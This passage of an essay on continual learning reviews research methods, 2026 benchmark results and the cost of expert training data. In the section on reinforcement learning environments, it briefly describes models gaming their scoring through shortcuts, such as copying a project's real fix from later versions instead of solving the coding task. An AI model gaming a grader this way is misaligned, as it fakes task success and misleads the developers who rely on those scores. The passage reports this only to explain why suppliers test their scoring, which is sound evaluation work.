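*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the field, mentions recent research suggesting that a network often keeps knowledge of earlier tasks even when it seems to have forgotten them. If so, a brief reminder might restore the old ability with much less training than teaching it again would take.

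### Losing the ability to learn

After enough training, a network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause occurs in networks whose units output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training makes a unit's total input negative for every example, small changes to its weights no longer affect its output. Training therefore stops adjusting those weights, and the unit keeps outputting zero. When this happens to many units, the network has fewer left to learn with.

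In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues measured the effect by training a network to tell two kinds of photograph apart, then two other kinds, and so on. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small number of little-used units to random values.

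Old knowledge can also be a bad starting point, even for a network that still learns well. Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作*, a Chinese news article from September 2026, describes a reinforcement learning system called FAME. Before each new task, FAME uses a statistical test to choose among three starting points: everything it has learned so far, the network from the previous task, and a fresh random network. After learning the task, it trains a second network to absorb the result while preserving earlier behaviour, with priority given to situations that were common in earlier tasks.

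FAME beat several other methods on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. But it sometimes did best by starting from scratch, so earlier specialities don't always help with later ones. Specialities built on the same language model probably have more in common than Atari games do, though.

### How many times must a model meet a fact?

Even when a model forgets nothing, training on a new document may teach it very little. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a model answer questions about short passages without seeing the passage. It got 31.9 per cent right before any training and only 33.4 per cent after fine-tuning on the passage.

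Rewriting the passage first works much better. In SEAL, a method Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model writes training material about a passage and then trains on it. Reinforcement learning rewards the material that leads to better answers. In Behrouz and colleagues' comparison, SEAL scored 46.7 per cent. When the model had to learn 200 passages together, SEAL scored 43.2 per cent and ordinary fine-tuning scored 32 per cent.

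A likely explanation is that training on many wordings teaches the model what they have in common, rather than how to reproduce one of them. Dennis and colleagues used a great many wordings, and they cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which varied wordings worked better than one.

A language model went through each project's conversations three times and listed the facts worth remembering. For each fact listed, it wrote 20 short conversations in which the fact would be useful. Because the three lists overlapped, each fact appeared in about 40 to 60 conversations. The small model then trained on all of these conversations eight times. It therefore trained on each fact roughly 320 to 480 times before it could answer 80 per cent of the questions, and training for longer brought no clear improvement.

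Behrouz and colleagues generated only five pieces of text for each of the 200 passages, and their best system answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly. The two groups used different models and questions, so their results don't show how many exposures a fact generally needs, but they do suggest that a handful is too few for reliable recall.

Whether this makes the model inefficient depends on what counts as data, as it did with EfficientZero's simulated play. A user may have mentioned a preference only once, with a language model writing the other training examples. The method is therefore efficient in its use of data from people, but it needs hundreds of times as many examples as a person who needs to hear something once. It also works only if the generated examples preserve the meaning of the original, which is harder to guarantee for an unfamiliar speciality than for a preference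 about function names.

### Moving knowledge from the input into the weights

A model can often use a document well while the document is in its input, so another approach is to copy that temporary ability into the weights. A developer runs two copies of the same model, a teacher with the document in its input and a student without it. Both predict the same text, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. The teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, so each position gives the student more to learn from than a single correct answer would. The student also learns any mistakes the teacher makes in interpreting the document.

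Cartridges, a related method that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not change the model's weights. It compresses the keys and values for a long text into a smaller set that software can load when needed. This saves memory but still requires choosing what to load.

Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, combine distillation with memories that change at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, the stored keys and values change with every token, and the weights don't change after training. Their design adds layers that update at speeds between these two. One layer might update its weights every thousand tokens, and the next every ten thousand.

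Each update to a fast layer could overwrite what that layer recently learned, so the system first goes through a phase called sleep. It computes the update but keeps the current model unchanged as the teacher. The student is a copy of that model with the update applied and a small block of new weights added to the next, slower layer. The system trains only the new block, until the student behaves like the teacher on text that the models generate themselves. It then switches to the student and clears temporary blocks from the fast layer to make room for new material.

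In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently read. Separate copies train on different pieces of this material, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing the pieces that improved a copy's performance. Dreaming extends SEAL.

To test the first phase alone, Behrouz and colleagues gave models material on two languages absent from their pretraining, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Models that relied on in-context learning translated each language fairly well when they learned it alone, but did much worse after learning both. A model with three stages of sleep did almost as well after learning both languages as it did after learning only one. Ordinary fine-tuning and Cartridges each did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages.

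Dreaming mattered more in the test with passages. The full system correctly answered 48.9 per cent of questions about a single passage, and removing dreaming lowered that to 35.7 per cent. So most of the improvement there came from dreaming, which rewrites the material, and the layers with different speeds added much less.

The main drawback is that the model needs new weights each time it sleeps. Behrouz and colleagues suggest setting aside unused weights in advance and activating them gradually, but a fixed reserve would eventually run out. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, and a sequence of two languages is very short for a system that is supposed to add specialities indefinitely.

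### Is the world too large to learn in advance?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that learning should not be a separate stage. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that "all learning is continual" and that the term "continual learning" is necessary only because of recent habits in AI. He and Javed, his former student, founded Oak Lab in 2026 to build systems that learn from their own experience for as long as they run.

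Their case rests on what they call the big world hypothesis. In a 2023 seminar at the University of Alberta, which Amii (2023) summarises, Javed argued that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, the system that has to act in it. The agent therefore can't fully represent the best action for every situation. It has to rely on approximations, and the most useful approximation depends on where it is and what is happening.

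Suppose a driver can remember only 100 of a city's 10,000 streets. A fixed set of 100 will be useless in most of the city, however long the driver trains before starting work. A driver with the same memory who keeps replacing distant streets with nearby ones will do much better.

Sutton gives the example of a home robot, according to notes titled *Rich Sutton* on one of his talks. Its designers can't know the owner's name, colleagues or projects in advance, so the robot must learn them after it arrives. He complains that a language model does all its learning beforehand.

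But a language model could keep the owner's name in a note. The hypothesis shows that a system must pick up some things after deployment, and context can supply many of them without any change to the weights. The case for changing the weights is stronger for skills that take months of practice, because those are hard to put in a note.

The driver also forgets on purpose, because with limited room in a very large world, the best system gives up old knowledge to make space for what it needs now. Premise 3 requires a system that accumulates specialities and keeps them all, which is harder. So even if Sutton and Javed are right that learning must never stop, a system of fixed size might still be unable to meet that requirement.

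According to the abstract in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every component of Oak, Sutton's proposed design, learns continually, and every weight has its own step size, which controls how far a single correction moves it. The system also learns these step sizes, so in principle it could barely change weights that hold settled knowledge while changing others quickly. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports Oak Lab's criticism that standard training spreads each error over all the weights and so absorbs noise. The lab wants to do without replay or stored data (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Its long-term target is a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts.

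On the podcast, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The photograph experiment doesn't establish that, because it showed that the method preserves the ability to learn new tasks, not the memory of old ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* adds that researchers have experimented with continual learning for decades, but on models far smaller than commercial ones.

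### Could long contexts and regular retraining be enough?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could have enormous effects without continual learning. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that broad training and in-context learning may be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Broad training would supply general skills, and the model would read local details as it worked. His main example is programming, where an engineer may need six months to learn a company's code, but a model can read it into its context.

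Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code records so much of what a newcomer has to learn. He has tried using models to choose clips from interview transcripts. They do what he calls a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't help them improve as he would an employee.

They also disagreed about how far contexts can grow. Amodei said a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and that longer contexts are a matter of engineering. Patel said context lengths had hardly grown for about two years, and that people notice models getting worse when the input is very long. Amodei thought this decline could happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they later offer.

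Context length may be a smaller obstacle than the lack of practice. At Patel's earlier estimate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee who works eight hours a day hears and reads about 2 million words in six months, or 2.7 million tokens. A context a few times longer than today's one million tokens would hold this, though recordings of screens and meetings would take up far more. But employees also practise during those months, and learn to do parts of the job without thinking. A model with a perfect transcript of the same months would still have to work out how to do those things from the transcript in every session.

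Regular retraining could make some of that knowledge permanent. Transformer describes retraining on everything as slow and expensive, but developers don't always start over. Kimi K2.5, for example, wasn't trained from scratch. Even retraining completely every month would cost about $2 billion a year, based on the $170 million estimated for Llama 3.1. That is a lot of money, but the cost would be spread across all users.

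Sun Ke, one of the researchers behind FAME, told Leiphone that scaling can relieve some forgetting in what he calls elementary intelligence. He doubts scaling can lead to superintelligence, because developers have to repeat the whole process each time, from collecting data to post-training. The Kimi example weakens his objection, though each update still happens only at the next training run.

Knowledge that belongs to one company and takes practice to use is the hardest case for Amodei's approach. A shared model can't learn it without the company's permission, and a long context is better at holding facts than at building skill. Jessy Lin, co-founder of the start-up Engram, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that poor understanding of new and changing contexts limits the usefulness of today's models more than a lack of raw intelligence does. Engram works on memory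 and continual learning, so she has a commercial reason for this view.

Amodei said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Until then, his approach puts as many skills as possible into the shared training, so developers have to collect data on each occupation in advance and train the model on it with today's inefficient methods. They would have to buy less of that data if the system could learn more on the job.

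## How well do current systems learn from experience?

In 2026 several groups measured how well existing systems could learn continually. Most of these systems store what they learn in long inputs, notes and saved files, so the results provide little evidence about learning that changes a model's weights.

### Separating learning from ability

A system that answers the twentieth question in a series correctly may have learned from the first nineteen, or it may have been able to answer all along. Rising scores don't settle the matter, because the later questions may be easier. So Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system in two ways on the same problems. One copy kept its experience from problem to problem, and the other started each problem afresh. They calculate the gain from experience as

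gain = (K − F) / (M − F)

where K is the average score of the copy that keeps its experience, F is the average score of the fresh copy and M is the highest possible score. If the fresh copy averages 0.6 out of 1 and the other averages 0.7, the gain is 25 per cent. A stronger model that averages 0.9 either way has a gain of zero.

The comparison works only if the problems share something the model didn't learn in pretraining, because the fresh copy also has everything learned there. Experience can't help if the problems have nothing in common, and most benchmarks have independent problems by design. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test for agents that act in physical settings, instead compares how well an agent does a hard task straight away with how well it does after two easier, related ones.

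### Six tasks with something to discover

In one task in Continual Learning Bench, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher if the system used fewer queries. Asawa and colleagues made the database awkward in realistic ways. Column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. A system that remembers these quirks can answer later questions with far fewer queries. After question 20, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

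The table covers all six tasks. The last column, calculated from the paper's raw scores, shows the gain of the best system overall, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its work in its input.

| Task | What a system can discover | Gain (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio channels | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24 |
| Fixing bugs | How two software projects organise their code | 23 |
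| Analysing disease studies | Which traits predict survival across five biased studies | 7 |
| Querying a database | Quirks of the tables and their contents | 25 |
| Playing poker | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | 3 |
| Forecasting furniture sales | Growth rates by product and city | 71 |

These gains average 25.4 per cent, the highest among the 12 systems that Asawa and colleagues tested. Without the furniture task the average would be about 16 per cent. In that task the fresh copy sees one shop's sales for one year, while the other copy can keep the files from earlier years. A good part of the gain may therefore come from keeping records.

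The 25.4 per cent also isn't a quarter of what a perfect learner would gain, because a perfect score on the database task requires answering every question, even the first, without any exploratory queries, which no learner could do. Experts checked that the tasks were learnable, but Asawa and colleagues report no scores for people, so it is hard to say how much a good human analyst would gain.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than software designed to manage memory. I'd put it less strongly. Sonnet 4.6 gained more with its full history than with a notepad it edited itself (25.4 against 18.2 per cent). But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained about 20 per cent both with the full history and with Mem0, a program that extracts facts and retrieves the relevant ones. It gained less than 9 per cent with either a notepad or ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons.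 The margins of error reach 9 points, and they leave out any error in the fresh copies' scores, because each fresh copy ran only once.

More capable models didn't necessarily learn more. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 per cent, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2 per cent, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4 per cent.

### Failures to revise beliefs

Some systems changed their conclusions on almost no evidence. One scored 0.945 on its furniture forecasts and concluded that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed in New York. It then forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. When its next score was 0.936, it concluded that it had underestimated sales of the bed and forecast growth of 16 per cent a year, reaching 580 by 2040. Each score covered 75 forecasts together, so a difference of 0.009 gave very little information about one bed.

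Other systems ignored evidence they already had. In the disease task, one system reached a study that didn't record the traits defining 28 of the 36 patient groups. Earlier studies had recorded many of those traits, and the system had notes on them. But it treated the 28 groups as part of some other study and gave them all the same survival estimate, which earned almost nothing. In the database task, systems often kept mistaken early assumptions even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

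Five of the 12 systems did worse at poker with experience than without it. Over 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of stake) with its notepad, while its fresh copy won 317.

Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first problem after each change in the environment separately from the gain on the problems that followed. Only older knowledge can help on that first problem, and GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing there. It adapted again after each change, which is useful, but premise 3 also requires older knowledge to survive the change.

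### Professional work in five levels

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on much longer assignments. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, each with five levels, and a system has to pass each level to reach the next. In one task, a system first works out which bug fixes in a newer processor design affect a team's older chips. At later levels it tests the fixes, adapts them to the old design and writes notices for customers.

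Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that supplies a model's input, carries out its actions and stores its notes. In one run, each system had a single attempt at each level. In the other, a system that failed a level got a second attempt and feedback on which broad category of requirement it had missed. This raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best combination, Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, improved from 42.2 to 47.7 per cent and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3 per cent).

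These figures don't isolate learning across tasks. A second attempt can succeed without any knowledge from earlier tasks, and there was no comparison copy that was reset before each task. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring retained knowledge would require a matched run with these resets.

The low completion rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. A system with a steady 75 per cent chance of passing each level would pass all five levels in 24 per cent of tasks (0.75⁵), even if it learned nothing. To pass a level, a system must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. If it satisfied each item 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 58 per cent of 27-item levels. The automatic grader also disagreed with human graders on about 3 per cent of items, enough to change the result for some levels.

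The harness made a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same six models in two harnesses and allowed a second attempt, the models passed an average of 28.2 per cent of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent in OpenClaw. But harnesses differ in more than memory, so this gap doesn't measure learning either.

### Experience as a head start

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, compared experienced agents with fresh copies. Each agent had 30 minutes to write and improve a program that made predictions from a dataset, then moved on to a related problem. The study used nine families of three to five problems each. After the runs, Qin and colleagues scored every solution on hidden data.

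The table gives the experienced agent's score minus the fresh copy's, on a 100-point scale. The middle column uses each agent's best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes, so agents that find good solutions early score higher.

| Model | First solution | Average over the 30 minutes | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
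| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The experienced agents' average lead fell from 24 points after a quarter of the time to 1.2 points by the deadline. Most of the advantage came from producing a first working solution sooner, and in some cases a better one. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes earlier. When Qin and colleagues adjusted for both the timing and the quality of the first solution, every agent's advantage turned negative.

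This resembles the learner in Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's model that has a fixed head start and whose advantage shrinks with practice. A head start is still useful, especially in a job with many short assignments. It matters less if the aim is to surpass the highest standard a fresh copy would ever reach.

Qin and colleagues also gave some agents only written summaries of earlier experiments, from either related or unrelated problems, and gave others no summaries. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of summary improved the final result by similar amounts. Perhaps the summaries helped mainly by reminding the agents of good research practice. However, most comparisons in the study use a single pair of runs, and the sequences of problems are short. On the artificial datasets, four of the five agents benefited more from experience on every later problem than on the first, so the benefit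 might be larger in longer sequences.

The order of tasks affects what a test can detect. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared memory designs on coding, research and language tasks. Differences in how well the designs picked up new knowledge appeared in carefully controlled task sequences but barely showed in ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, gains were often small, and stored memories sometimes made performance worse.

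Other results are also mixed. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains. Working through them in order generally helped, but the size of the benefit varied widely by model and domain. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang et al., 2026) studied programs that automatically improve an agent, and found that successive improvements added up only when the process also guarded against changes that damaged existing performance.

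### Rapid learning in unfamiliar games

Systems have improved much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded. Players have to discover the rules, controls and goal themselves. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels recombine a game's mechanics into harder puzzles. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for tests that ARC Prize runs and 55 for a competition.

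The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person needs. As ARC Prize explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is

(h / a)²

where h is a typical human's number of actions and a is the system's. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. *VISTA* (2026) sets out the remaining rules. The human figure comes from first-time players who completed the level, an unfinished level scores zero, and no level can score more than 115 per cent. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a system matches people on the first level of a three-level game, takes twice as many actions on the second and fails the third. Its score is

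(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 25 per cent

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on easy levels can't make up for failing a hard one.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent with the same harness in September 2026. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists competition entries separately from frontier models because the entries run offline on one graphics processor for nine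 hours.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline comes from tests of about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep their advantage in action efficiency.

Counting actions measures how much experience a system needs, but not how much computation it does between actions, much as counting real steps left out EfficientZero's simulated play. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals. ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

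### How fast learning and weak accumulation fit together

In these games, a player can test a guess with one action and see the result immediately. The rules stay the same, so a lesson from level 2 usually still applies at level 5. But the poker opponents and the database change partway through, and the disease task gives no score between studies. In those tasks, a system has to judge which of its old beliefs still hold, and many of the failures occurred there.

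ARC-AGI-3 also measures learning within one game. It is good evidence that a model with a foundation can learn something unfamiliar from as little experience as a person needs, which supports the argument's second premise for in-context learning. Its score doesn't show whether a system learns its fiftieth game faster because of the first 49, or whether it can still play the first one afterwards. The age of the models may also explain some of the contrast, since Asawa, Zhao, Qin and their colleagues didn't test Astra.

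Scores also depend heavily on what the software preserves. Astra with no reasoning effort scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, far above its 62.7 per cent at maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol from retaining its reasoning and condensing long conversations. Strands Agents reports 99.95 per cent for Opus 5 in its own harness, against 30.16 per cent on the leaderboard, but that is a vendor's own claim.

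Like the notepads in Continual Learning Bench, the Standard harness requires the model to decide in advance what will matter later. Astra and Sonnet 4.6 both did much better when the software kept more of their earlier work. A poor result on a memory test may therefore reflect the harness more than the model, and better software could quickly improve the result. But a game is short, and a system that kept adding specialities for years would eventually have to discard or compress most of its history, or move it into its weights.

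### What would count for or against the premise

Premise 3 is about what a system could do if it learned continually, so the failures of current systems don't refute it. Those failures do show that storing experience isn't enough to produce such a system.

Good evidence for the premise would be a single system that learned dozens of occupations in turn. It would have to outperform a fresh copy at the end of learning each occupation, not just at the start, and still do well on the first after learning the last. It also shouldn't need more data for each new occupation as it learned more of them. The premise doesn't require one occupation to make the next easier to learn, so it could be true even if related and unrelated experience helped equally.

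The premise would be less plausible if the gain kept falling as a system's history grew, even with plenty of room for improvement and the best available ways of updating notes and weights. That would suggest that specialities interfere with each other. The evidence would be weaker if only the notes had been updated, because training the weights might still work.

The Continual Learning Exam could provide part of this evidence with small changes. Each system already works through 120 tasks in a fixed sequence and keeps its notes throughout. Zhao and colleagues could add a run that resets the system before every task, and end the original run with new versions of the first few tasks.

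## What does it cost to teach a model a new speciality?

Today's systems keep little of what they learn while in use, so developers teach most specialities in advance, with data they buy or build. The fourth premise is that developers could afford the data for each speciality if models learned efficiently. The savings would depend on what it costs to teach a speciality now and how many specialities there are.

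### How developers teach a skill

The most direct method is to train the model on experts' demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, according to Forethought. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, say a developer can train on a single good demonstration. The method suits tasks that are easy for experts to demonstrate but hard to score automatically.

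Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A maths problem may have one correct answer, but two good legal memos can look quite different. So an expert writes a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain, and a language model marks each attempt against it. The marker can be weaker than the model in training, because the expert has already done the hard thinking. In an interview on TMTPost, He Yunzhong, a researcher at the data firm Scale AI, compares the marker to a teaching assistant who marks exams with the professor's scoring guide.

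To teach work that involves software, suppliers build reinforcement learning environments, which combine scored tasks with the files and programs the model needs. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data firm Mercor, describes one for legal work in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on and outlined the emails, messages and files it would have produced. Mercor filled in the documents, partly with AI, and loaded them into copies of office programs. In one task, the model has to find the relevant facts in the files and compare two companies' maximum liability under an oil law. Its answer is scored against a rubric.

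Much of the work goes into checking the scoring, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including shortcuts. In a coding task, for example, a model might look up later versions of the project and copy the real fix. Suppliers therefore run trial attempts, look for shortcuts and revise the scoring many times.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing when all of them fail or all of them succeed. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent. At 2 per cent, a batch of 64 rollouts has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one success. One person said a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. Developers therefore have to keep buying harder tasks as the model improves.

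### What the data costs

The table gives typical prices. The hourly rate comes from Mercor's own guide, as cited in Lee (2026), *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가*. The other prices come from Barber and Denain.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| An hour of an expert's time | $75 to $200 or more |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex program such as Slack | about $300,000 |

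Much of the price of a task is expert pay. Foody told Sequoia Capital that a ten-hour task at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 in pay. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that experts receive about two thirds of Mercor's revenue. At that share, Mercor would charge about $2,250 for the task. Foody says few agents have trained on work that takes more than ten hours, and he expects tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At the same hourly rate, a 1,000-hour task would cost $150,000 in pay.

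A copied program is expensive, but it can be used for hundreds of tasks. The $300,000 copy of Slack adds $600 to the cost of each task if it is used for 500. Suppliers also charge less when they can resell their work. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

Developers also have to pay for the computing power used in rollouts. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected the average attempt at a task to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts would cost $480, or $2,400 if a developer used the task in five training runs. They concluded that developers should pay thousands of dollars for a good task, since a poor one wastes the computing power. Their estimate is probably too high, because $15 was the retail price of a leading model's output and their company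 sells environments.

Prices could rise as the easiest data runs out. He Yunzhong says in a TMTPost interview that data firms soon collected most of the easy-to-get expert rubrics, and that demand then moved towards environments. Sun Yiyou, a Berkeley researcher, disagrees in the same interview and thinks rubrics still miss much of experts' judgement. He Yunzhong partly accepts this and says he meant rubrics for text-only conversations.

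### How much developers spend

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and 91 per cent of it came from developers of foundation models, as 茄子 reports from a financial document obtained by The Information. Scale AI's revenue passed $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. Another rival, Surge AI, had revenue of $1.2 billion, according to the podcast notes for The Neuron's *Inside the Secret Labs Where AI Learns to Work* (2026). Most of this money goes to the experts. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that by July Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day.

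These figures allow a rough check on the hourly rate. Two thirds of Mercor's half-year revenue is about $410 million. In February it was paying out about $1.5 million a day, according to Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026). If it paid that much every day of the first quarter, about $275 million remained for the second. Foody says experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, which comes to $110 an hour, less than the $150 in his example.

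Foody also says a leading laboratory might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, they would cost $100 million, almost as much as Mercor's average monthly revenue from all its customers. So either most of those tasks cost far less than $2,000 or laboratories rarely buy that many.

Data of this kind is still cheap compared with computing power. By September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A year later, it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms on environments and other data, according to Forbes, as relayed in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

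### Does training in one field carry over to another?

If training a model in one occupation taught it much of what it needed for the next, developers would need to buy far less data. In one encouraging experiment, which Foody described to Sequoia Capital, Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 professional tasks, using about $500,000 of computing power. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 per cent. It also improved on two other tests of professional work, one of which did not include the folders of documents it had practised on, and made small gains on some other benchmarks.

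At $2,000 a task, the data would have cost $3.6 million, so the total would be about $4 million. The model was still far from usable as a lawyer. Foody didn't explain how Mercor kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks, and his company sells this kind of data.

Others see less transfer. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026) that some generalisation happens, but with "fundamental limitations". The founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to produce but carry over less well to other abilities. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel cites job advertisements for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. A developer would be unlikely to pay for this work if models learned the skill from other office tasks.

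None of this is a measurement. Data firms gain by saying that skills don't transfer, because customers then need more data, or by saying that they do, because each purchase is then worth more. A better test would be to train a model on several occupations, one after another, and measure how much less data each new one took.

### Adding up the cost

A simple model brings these quantities together:

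total cost = F + n × d × p

F is the cost of the foundation, n is the number of specialities, d is the hours of data each one needs and p is the price per hour. The foundation costs the same however many specialities a developer adds, so the comparison below leaves it out.

Forethought's proposal to record 1,000 people in each occupation for four months gives a value for d. A third of a 2,080-hour working year is 693 hours, so the recordings would contain 693,000 hours. Forethought had in mind a much better learner than today's, which makes this a generous assumption for an inefficient one. It also gives no prices. At an illustrative $50 an hour, one occupation would cost

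1,000 × 693 × $50 ≈ $35 million

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. Data for 900 occupations would cost about $31 billion, which a few large companies could pay. At its late-2026 rate, Anthropic would spend more than that on computing in ten months.

But an occupation is a broad category. Foody writes that an agent has to know both how a task gets done and how a particular company does it. If there were 100,000 narrower specialities and each needed as much data as an occupation, teaching them all would cost about $3.5 trillion. A learner that needed only one worker's year (2,000 hours) for each could cover them all for $10 billion.

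The benefit of efficient learning depends on how many people do the work. For each speciality, the next table shows the cost of teaching a model divided by the number of people who work in that speciality.

| People who do the work | Inefficient learner, cost per person | Efficient learner, cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $35 | 10 cents |
| 10,000 | $3,500 | $10 |
| 100 | $350,000 | $1,000 |
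| 10 | $3.5 million | $10,000 |

Efficiency saves about $35 per worker in an occupation with a million workers, which is trivial next to a salary, but nearly $350,000 per worker in a speciality with 100. If a trained model were worth $30,000 per worker over its useful life, the inefficient learner would pay for itself only in specialities with at least 1,155 people, compared with four for the efficient one.

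Changing the assumptions moves the totals a great deal.

| Assumption | Inefficient learner, 900 occupations | Inefficient learner, 100,000 specialities | Efficient learner, 100,000 specialities |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $31 billion | $3.5 trillion | $10 billion |
| $150 an hour | $94 billion | $10.4 trillion | $30 billion |
| Nine tenths of the data carries over from other fields | $3.1 billion | $350 billion | $1 billion |
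| The inefficient learner needs ten times as much data | $310 billion | $35 trillion | $10 billion |

The price could also fall below $50 an hour. People who wear a camera while doing their normal job might accept an extra $5 an hour, which would cut every total in the first row to a tenth. But their employers would probably want to be paid too. Physical work may cost more. Lee cites a supplier's estimate of $80 to $150 an hour for recording movements to train humanoid robots.

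How much data carries over from one speciality to another matters most for the rare specialities. If nine tenths carries over, the $3.5 trillion falls to $350 billion, which is still as much as the maximum that Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest in 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 천문학적 AI 투자⋯美 빅테크, 어디에 얼마나 쓰나*. Narrow specialities within one occupation probably share most of their content, so the share may be even higher for them, but the evidence on transfer is too thin to say.

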